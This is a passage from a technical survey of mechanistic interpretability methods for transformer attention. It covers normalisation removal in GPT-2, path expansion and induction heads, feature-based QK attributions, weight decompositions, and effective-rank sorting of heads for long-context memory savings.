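Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, removed layer normalisation from GPT-2 small by training it further on 500 million tokens while gradually replacing the normalisation layers. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, extended the method to all four GPT-2 sizes, up to 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced each σ with its average over a batch of text, one layer at a time, because removing all the normalisation at once damaged the model irreparably. They also added a training penalty for variation in σ between positions.

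Attention needs only the normalisation inside the layers to be gone, not the one before the final prediction. Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, tested both versions. Instead of removing layers one by one, they faded out all the chosen ones together. The table gives the loss on OpenWebText after further training:

| GPT-2 size | Normalisation kept | All removed (Baroni and colleagues) | Only internal removed (Kanavalau and colleagues) | All removed (Kanavalau and colleagues) |
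|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 3.058 | 3.069 |
| Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 2.755 | 2.772 |
| Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 2.628 | 2.623 |
| XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 2.514 | 2.531 |

The largest increase, 0.067 for GPT-2 small, raises perplexity by about 7%. Most of the others are below 2% or 3%. Baroni and colleagues found that longer training did not close the gap, so normalisation seems to give a small but lasting benefit.

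On The Pile, a broader collection of text, the normalisation-free GPT-2 XL of Baroni and colleagues had a median loss of 1.09, close to the original's 1.01, but an average loss of 130. Almost all of that average came from a handful of sequences on which the model was extremely confident and wrong. Their normalisation-free models were overconfident in general. Kanavalau and colleagues explain that the final normalisation helps limit this overconfidence because, without it, a model can lower its loss on tokens it already predicts correctly just by making its output scores larger.

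Kanavalau and colleagues also trained rotary models with 1 to 30 million parameters from scratch on simple stories, fading out normalisation during training. Removing the internal normalisation layers raised the loss by 0.7% to 1.5%, and removing all the normalisation layers raised it by 0.8% to 1.8%. Nobody has shown that this method works for models with billions of parameters.

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) reports an even smaller increase in loss. It removed all 25 normalisation layers from a model of GPT-2's size that uses sparsemax, an alternative to softmax that gives many positions a weight of exactly zero. The loss rose by only 0.0087, to 3.206. But the normalisation-free model had 5,000 more training steps than the model it was compared with, which may have offset some of the damage. Measuring the full effect of removal requires a comparison model with the same extra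 training. Without one, removal would appear not to harm GPT-2 small, since the normalisation-free version of Baroni and colleagues had a lower loss than the original model (3.080 against 3.101).

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* also checked the folding. Merging the constants into the weights changed no output score by more than 0.00007 and never changed the model's top prediction.

A derivation from such a model is exact for that model but may not describe the original. In experiments by Baroni and colleagues, the first token's vector grew to a length of about 3,600 in GPT-2 medium with normalisation, but stayed between about 300 and 500 without it. The share of heads that gave the first token at least 30% of their attention fell from 55.3% to 45.3%. Most sinks remained without the divisor that Kamoda and colleagues identified, perhaps because the further training let the heads form them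 in another way.

Catruna and Radoi (2026), in *Induction in Both Directions*, found a similar difference in small attention-only models that fill in masked words. Removing normalisation from their two-layer models barely changed perplexity, which went from 117.5 to 117.2. But the models' score on an induction task, which measures how much a repeated sequence helps prediction, fell from 4.13 to 3.67. In the three-layer models it rose slightly, from 4.47 to 4.64. Catruna and Radoi leave open whether the mechanisms they derived from the converted models also operate in the originals. Similar losses do not guarantee similar attention patterns, so an analyst who wants to draw conclusions about an original model should measure how much the two models' patterns differ on the same texts.

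## Later layers and larger models

After the first layer, an attention score no longer depends only on two tokens and their positions, because earlier heads have moved information between positions. In attention-only models, an analyst can still expand the score exactly. For models with MLP layers, researchers replace token embeddings with learned features or split the query and key matrices into simpler pieces.

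### Expanding a second-layer score

Take an attention-only model without layer normalisation. Write e_i for the embedding of the token at position i, including its position vector if the model adds one. For each first-layer head h, write W_OV^h for the product of its value and output matrices, and A^h_ik for its attention weight from position i to position k. After the first layer, the residual stream vector at position i is

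x_i = e_i + sum over h and k of A^h_ik e_k W_OV^h

Putting this sum on both sides of the score formula and multiplying out gives four kinds of term. W_QK belongs to the second-layer head, and the formulas leave out the sums over heads and positions and the division by √d_head:

| Term | Formula | First-layer attention needed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | e_i W_QK e_j^T | None |
| Q-composition | A^h_ik e_k W_OV^h W_QK e_j^T | From position i |
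| K-composition | A^h_jl e_i W_QK (W_OV^h)^T e_l^T | From position j |
| Both | A^h_ik A^g_jl e_k W_OV^h W_QK (W_OV^g)^T e_l^T | From positions i and j |

Elhage and colleagues call this a path expansion because each term follows one route from a pair of tokens to the score. An earlier head changes the query in Q-composition and the key in K-composition.

With 12 heads in the first layer, there are 1 + 12 + 12 + 144 = 169 terms. The weights determine a vocabulary-by-vocabulary table for each term, and an analyst can store all the tables for one head as 13 sets of query vectors and 13 sets of key vectors. At the size of GPT-2 small, these vectors contain about 84 million numbers.

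The attention weights in the formulas depend on the text. For a given text, the analyst can calculate them from the parameters and use them to get the second-layer scores, but this amounts to running the model.

The number of terms also grows quickly with depth, because each layer of 12 heads multiplies the number of routes into the residual stream by 13. In an attention-only model with 12 such layers, a last-layer score would have 13^22 terms, or about 3 × 10^24. Many of these terms may be negligible. Elhage and colleagues found that routes through two heads contributed little to the predictions of a two-layer model, though they suspect that these routes matter more in larger models.

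### The induction head

Elhage and colleagues found that small two-layer models mainly used composition between heads to form induction heads, which attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. A previous-token head in the first layer copies each token's identity to the next position. The induction head, in the second layer, then compares its query, which contains the current token, with keys that contain the token before each key position.

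In a toy version, the residual stream has one block of entries for the current token and another for the preceding one. The first-layer head gives 0.9 of its attention to the previous position and 0.1 to its own, and copies what it finds from the first block to the second. The second-layer head compares the first block of the query with the second block of the key, and a full match scores 8. On a text made of a start marker followed by A B C A, the last A gives these scores:

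| Key | What the first-layer head wrote there | Score | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start marker | Start marker | 0 | 0.001 |
| A at 1 | 0.9 start marker + 0.1 A | 0.8 | 0.002 |
| B at 2 | 0.9 A + 0.1 B | 7.2 | 0.995 |
| C at 3 | 0.9 B + 0.1 C | 0 | 0.001 |
| A at 4 | 0.9 C + 0.1 A | 0.8 | 0.002 |

All these scores come from K-composition. The direct term is zero for every pair of tokens, so an analyst who used only the token-pair score table would predict an attention weight of 0.2 for each position.

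Replacing the first A with C doesn't change the query token (A at position 4) or the key token (B at position 2), but B's score falls from 7.2 to 0 and its attention weight falls from 0.995 to 0.161.

The full-match score of 8 comes from the weights of the two heads, and the factor of 0.9 comes from the first-layer attention pattern. If that pattern were more spread out and gave the previous position only 0.6, B would score 4.8, and its attention relative to the start marker would be 11 times lower. A modest error in a first-layer attention weight can therefore cause a large error in the second layer.

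Induction heads in real models are more complicated than the idealised version. The first-layer head that Elhage and colleagues found attends mainly to the previous token, but also to the current token and the token two positions back. Other two-layer models have a first-layer head that attends further back, presumably so that an induction head can match more than one preceding token. Models that add position vectors to the residual stream can also use those vectors to implement induction in a second way.

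To test their account, Elhage and colleagues recorded a model's attention on sequences of random tokens repeated three times. Knowledge of which words usually follow each other is useless on such sequences, but the heads still attended to the predicted positions. They also analysed the weights, applying their eigenvalue test for copying to the value-output table and using the same test to check whether the K-composition table matches tokens with themselves. Both tables had strongly positive eigenvalues for all the induction heads.

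Elhage and colleagues argue that this second test is not circular, even though they first noticed these heads for their strong K-composition. Strong composition can be positive or negative, so an earlier head could just as well lower the score when two tokens match instead of raising it.

### Finding connected heads from their weights

To find heads that compose, Elhage and colleagues multiply the matrices of an earlier and a later head and measure the size of the result. For K-composition, their composition score is

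‖W_QK (W_OV)^T‖ / (‖W_QK‖ × ‖W_OV‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the Frobenius norm. They then subtract the value expected for random matrices. The original diagram for their two-layer model showed significant K-composition with only one first-layer head, though a corrected version, mentioned earlier, shows more interaction.

Yamagiwa and colleagues object that the composition score gives extra weight to directions with large singular values. Their alternative, the projection kernel, measures how much the subspace one head writes to overlaps with the subspace another head reads from. In GPT-2 small it ranges from 0 for no overlap to 64 for identical subspaces. Two random subspaces average 64²/768, or about 5.3.

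One comparison of the projection kernel and the composition score used the two strongest previous-token heads and the two strongest induction heads of a two-layer attention-only model. The projection kernel was high only for the connections from both previous-token heads to the top induction head. The composition score was high for just one of these connections, and relatively high for many other pairs of heads.

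In GPT-2 small, the two measures rank all pairs of heads similarly, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.89. But among pairs in the top 3% by either measure, the correlations are only −0.25 to 0.19, so the list of strongest connections depends heavily on the choice of measure. The projection kernel's list includes connections from previous-token heads in layers 4 and 5 to induction heads, as the theory predicts. The calculation uses no text, but the labels "previous-token" and "induction" come from how the heads behave on text.

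A strong connection between two heads shows that the later one can read what the earlier one writes. It does not give an attention score, which also depends on what the earlier head attended to.

### What MLP layers add to the difficulty

An MLP layer applies a nonlinear function to the combined input at a position, not to each contribution separately. Suppose a neuron outputs the amount by which its input exceeds 1, and two heads each add 0.8 to that input. Together they produce an output of 0.6, but either head alone would produce nothing, so there is no natural way to split the output between them.

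The analyst can still treat the MLP's output as another part of the residual stream vector and expand the score exactly. But the analyst can't look that part up in a table of tokens, because it depends on everything that reached the position. With the calibrated denominators from the previous section, the analyst can roughly predict the inputs of some neurons in GPT-2's first MLP layer. Those neurons' outputs then mix with everything else that later heads read.

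Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, measured how closely such effects add up. They split the matrix that feeds the neurons in layer 8 of GPT-2 small into 1,536 pieces and compared the effect of removing two pieces together with the sum of the effects of removing each separately. Among the 128 most influential pieces, the difference averaged about 9% of the typical effect of a single piece, and 22% for the strongest pair. Each interaction is modest, but there are over a million possible pairs among the 1,536 pieces.

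MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Elhage and colleagues conclude that their methods can explain less than the remaining third, because many attention heads also interact with MLP layers. Even so, they report that large models contain many induction heads, formed mainly through K-composition with a previous-token head.

### Learned features in place of tokens

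Features learned from the model's activations can replace token embeddings. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild residual stream vectors as sums of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Each dictionary vector is a feature, which researchers label by looking at the texts where it is active. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) uses such features to expand attention scores at any layer of Anthropic's models into terms called QK attributions.

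Write d_f for the vector of feature f and a_f(i) for how active it is at position i. The residual stream vector is then

x_i = sum over f of a_f(i) d_f + b + r_i

where b is a fixed bias and r_i is the part that the autoencoder fails to rebuild. Putting this into the score formula gives

s_ij = (sum over f and g of a_f(i) a_g(j) d_f W_QK d_g^T + terms with b or r) / √d_head

The factor d_f W_QK d_g^T corresponds to an entry in the token-pair score table. Once the dictionary exists, an analyst can compute this factor for any two features without running the model. But the dictionary is trained on recorded activations, and the analyst must run the model on the text to find which features are active and how strongly. Layer normalisation adds a scaling that also depends on the run, and in models with rotary position embeddings, each distance between tokens has its own table.

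The terms always add up to the exact score, because r_i contains whatever the features miss. An exact sum is therefore not evidence that the features explain the score. How well they explain it depends on how much of the score comes from terms containing r.

### The "Aunt Sally" case

Kamath and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model continues with "Sally". An earlier version of their method had shown that information moved from the first "Sally" to the end of the prompt, but not why the heads attended there.

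The QK attributions suggest that the relevant heads combine two rules, attending to names in general and to names of aunts or uncles in particular. The second rule depends on a feature at "Sally" that marks it as the name of an aunt or uncle. The token alone does not contain this information, so earlier heads must have moved it from "Aunt" to "Sally", as in the toy induction head.

The attributions for those earlier heads also fit this account. Their scores come mainly from a "first name" feature at "Sally" and a feature for titles before names at "Aunt". These heads attend to the previous token here, apparently because it is a title rather than because of its position. Kamath and colleagues left out the effect of position, which would matter if the prompt contained several names with titles.

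To test the second rule, they reduced the "name of aunt/uncle" features at "Sally", but only when calculating keys for the relevant heads. This did not change the information the heads could move from "Sally". The model then stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead. This is good evidence that the features guide attention in this prompt.

The intervention had to cover about 3% to 10% of the model's heads. Kamath and colleagues suspect that when one head stops attending to "Sally", later heads compensate. When they held the attention patterns of all other heads fixed, the intervention needed fewer than half as many heads.

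One pair of features rarely explains a score, as a variant with "Aunt Mary Sue" shows. When the prompt ends in "Aunt Mary", the query feature for "Mary" interacts with a key feature for the token after "Mary", and features for names of aunts and uncles interact with each other. The mixed pairs, such as "Mary" with the aunt-or-uncle feature, contribute little. The score therefore sums at least two separate matches, and Kamath and colleagues also found several weaker ones.

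Other prompts involve more abstract features. When the model answers a multiple-choice question, some heads attend to features that mark an answer as correct, and attend more strongly when the context calls for a choice. In a French prompt that asks for the opposite of "petit" (small), query-side features for "opposite" influence attention. Suppressing them made the model predict words similar in meaning to "petit", such as "peu" and "faible".

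### Scores do not explain the competition

Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that their method explains attention scores but not the attention pattern. Softmax makes positions compete for attention, so explaining why a head attends to one position may require explaining why it does not attend to another.

Suppose a prompt contains the names "Sally" and "Mary". Being a name adds 4 to the score of each, and being an aunt's name adds another 2 to "Sally" only. The smaller term alone gives "Sally" about 7.4 times as much attention as "Mary", because the 4 is added to both scores and cancels in the softmax. An explanation of the score for "Sally" that ranks terms by size would still list the general preference for names first.

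An analyst can correct for this by subtracting each term's contribution at a rival position from its contribution at the chosen one. Attributions, including negative ones, are available at every position, but it is hard to find the rivals and inhibiting terms that matter in a long text. Kamath and colleagues still do this by hand.

### Splitting the query and key matrices

Bushnaq and colleagues split the parameters instead of the activations. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition, expresses W_Q and W_K as sums of simple pieces. Each piece computes one number from the residual stream and adds a fixed vector, scaled by that number, to the query or the key. The pieces are trained on text so that only a few matter on any one input. Removing any combination of the others should not change the output much, and training searches for the combinations that change it most.

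Layer 1 (counting from 0) of the four-layer, 67-million-parameter model introduced earlier uses 15 query pieces and 48 key pieces. These form 720 pairs, compared with the 2.5 billion pairs of tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary. Most pieces act in several heads at once, so a pair can describe behaviour that the heads share.

Write r_q for the vector with which a query piece reads and w_q for the vector it writes in one head, and r_k and w_k for those of a key piece. The model uses rotary embeddings, so the pair's contribution to the score, before division by √d_head, is

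(x_i r_q) × (w_q R(i − j) w_k^T) × (x_j r_k)

The middle factor comes from the weights, and the outer two depend on the text. Bushnaq and colleagues call the product of all three the data-dependent interaction strength. Their static interaction strength replaces the outer factors with the lengths of r_q and r_k. Its sign comes from average activations on text, and training on text produced the pieces, so the static measure does not come from the weights alone.

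Three pairs show when the static measure is enough:

| Query piece | Key piece | Static strength | Effect on text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matters on 96.7% of tokens | Matters on 99.8% of tokens | Highest at short distances | Attention to recent tokens |
| The same piece | Matters on 16% of tokens, mostly punctuation and line breaks | Higher at longer distances | Attention to earlier boundaries in the text |
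| Active on verbs such as "is" and "seems" | Active on "it" | Highest in head 3 | Attention from the verb to an earlier "it" |

The first pair produces the previous-token behaviour described earlier. Both of its pieces matter almost everywhere, so the static strength at each distance is a good guide to how the pair affects the scores.

The second pair's static strength shows how much a comma at a given distance could raise the score, but not whether there is a comma at that distance. Even with the activations, the pair does not fully explain the pattern, because its static strength is higher at long distances, yet several heads attend only to nearby punctuation. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that other contributions to the scores may compete with the pair's.

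The third pair detects phrases such as "it is", but on text it matches too broadly. A verb late in a passage can attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. An analyst who saw only the two pieces and their static strength might have concluded that the head identifies the verb's grammatical subject.

### Sparse weight decomposition in one case

Yan and colleagues approximate each weight matrix by the product of two matrices that are mostly zeros. This also splits queries and keys into pieces, but each piece reads from and writes to only a few entries. The method fits the pieces directly to the matrix, using a small amount of text to show which inputs it normally receives. Fitting all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small used 4.19 million tokens.

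To find interpretable pairs, they first took the 16 query pieces and 16 key pieces with the longest write vectors in each of the 144 heads and used the weights to compute the dot products of all 256 pairs. They then ran the five strongest pairs from each head on three prompts, for a total of 2,160 evaluations. The clearest response came from head 3 in layer 9 on the prompt "When Mary gave John the book, he thanked".

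For this head and prompt, the mean KL divergence between the original and reconstructed attention patterns was 0.0405. If the KL divergence uses natural logarithms, Pinsker's inequality limits the total variation distance to √(KL/2), so on average at most about 14% of the attention was in the wrong place. The actual share may be much lower. The reconstruction is close, but an upper limit of 14% would not count as a match in the earlier tests of exact derivations.

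The selected pair added 4.26 to the scores on average. Its contribution was negative for the first token, "When", and positive for most later ones. Removing the query piece moved attention sharply towards "When", raised the KL divergence to 2.496 and changed one attention weight by 0.775. The shift towards "When" matches the signs of the pair's contributions, so the piece affects attention as expected on this prompt.

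Yan and colleagues describe this as a single selected case. The reconstruction error for queries, keys and values was below 4% in every layer, which is broader evidence that the matrices themselves are close to the originals. But even a small relative error can matter in heads with large scores, as explained earlier.

They also tested a version that uses no text, on one MLP matrix. With 75% fewer nonzero numbers than the original matrix, its relative error was 0.366, compared with 0.415 for the version fitted with text. But the version fitted with text preserved the model's predictions better when the pieces were very sparse. Fitting without text treats all inputs as equally important, including those the model never produces. Nobody has yet shown that the text-free version preserves attention patterns, which would be the more relevant test here.

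### Singular vectors and features

A singular value decomposition of W_QK needs neither text nor training. It writes the score before division as

s = sum over n of σ_n (x_i u_n) (v_n x_j^T)

with at most d_head terms. Each u_n is a direction that the head reads from the query position, v_n is the matching direction at the key position, and σ_n is the strength of the match. If these directions coincided with meaningful features, an analyst could read a head's matching rules directly from its weights.

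There is no general reason for singular vectors to match learned features, because singular vectors on the same side must be at right angles to each other and learned features need not be. Suppose a head has two rules of equal strength. One matches the query feature (1, 0) with the key feature (1, 0), and the other matches the query feature (0.6, 0.8) with the key feature (0, 1). Then W_QK has the rows (1, 0.6) and (0, 0.8). Its strongest singular direction is (0.894, 0.447) on the query side and (0.707, 0.707) on the key side. Each is halfway between the two features on its side, so the strongest component mixes both rules even though the decomposition is exact.

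The directions can also be arbitrary. If both rules had perpendicular features and equal strength, the two singular values would be equal, and any rotated pair of directions would work equally well. A head may use more features than it has dimensions, but the number of singular vectors is fixed. Bushnaq and colleagues liken their method to a singular value decomposition without this limit, in which the pieces must also reflect effects on the model's output.

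Experiments on singular vectors as units of explanation are still indirect. Yan and colleagues compared the exact singular value decomposition of an MLP output matrix in GPT-2 small with their own decomposition into sparse pieces. The singular components needed more nonzero connections to preserve the same behaviour, though on some tasks they were competitive in the number of components. This does not settle whether singular vectors are good units of explanation for W_QK, whose components are matched pairs of query and key directions. Settling that would require comparing the singular vectors with features found independently in the activations of the same layer.

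### Sorting heads without data

A less ambitious use of W_QK is to predict what kind of attention a head has. *Autonomy-of-Heads* (Yang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the heads of large models into retrieval heads, which need access to the whole text, and streaming heads, which mostly attend to the first and most recent tokens. A model can then store fewer keys and values for the streaming heads, which saves memory on long texts.

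The method uses only the singular values of W_QK. It divides them by their sum to get shares p_n, and calculates the effective rank:

effective rank = exp(−sum over n of p_n log p_n)

The effective rank is 1 if only one singular value is nonzero, and d_head if all are equal. Yang and colleagues classify heads with low effective rank as retrieval heads, on the theory that they match content along a few dominant directions. As with the score table, they compute the singular values from small 128-by-128 matrices without forming W_QK.

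They first compared the effective rank with recorded attention in Qwen2.5-7B. Heads with a lower effective rank tended to attend further back, and each head's typical distance was similar in texts of 4,000 and 100,000 tokens. They then hid a passkey in texts of about 32,000 tokens and asked Llama-3.1-8B to retrieve it. Limiting heads with low effective rank to the first 128 and last 256 tokens quickly destroyed retrieval, while the same limit on heads with high effective rank had little effect.

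The broadest test used LongBench, a set of 21 tasks on long texts. Half the heads kept access to the whole text, and the other half saw only the first and most recent tokens:

| Selection of heads with full access | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| All heads | 39.10 | 48.65 |
| Lowest effective rank | 38.78 | 47.55 |
| DuoAttention, a trained selection method | 36.68 | 45.81 |
| Random | 29.53 | 30.89 |
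| Highest effective rank | 21.45 | 23.31 |

The gap between the lowest and highest effective ranks is strong evidence that the measure is related to what heads do. The method ignores rotary embeddings, but this seems to matter little. When Yang and colleagues included rotations for distances of up to 128,000 tokens, the ranking of heads within each layer barely changed, with correlations above 0.98.

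The proposed explanation is less certain than the result. If retrieval heads simply had a few dominant matching directions, stable rank should also identify them, because it measures how concentrated the singular values are (it is the sum of their squares divided by the largest square). But selecting heads by stable rank gave Llama-3.1-8B a score of only 32.46, barely better than random selection.

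The two measures can differ greatly. A head with one singular value of 10 and 63 values of 1 has a stable rank of 1.6 but an effective rank of about 53, because the many small values together outweigh the large one. Effective rank's success may therefore depend more on how few weak directions a head has than on how strong its main ones are. Neither measure accounts for how often the model's residual stream vectors point in those directions.

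The labels also don't reveal which tokens a head will attend to, only that it probably needs distant text. Sorting the heads takes no data, but deciding how many to keep does. Yang and colleagues manually set the same share of retrieval heads in every layer and found that about half gave the best balance between accuracy and efficiency on LongBench.
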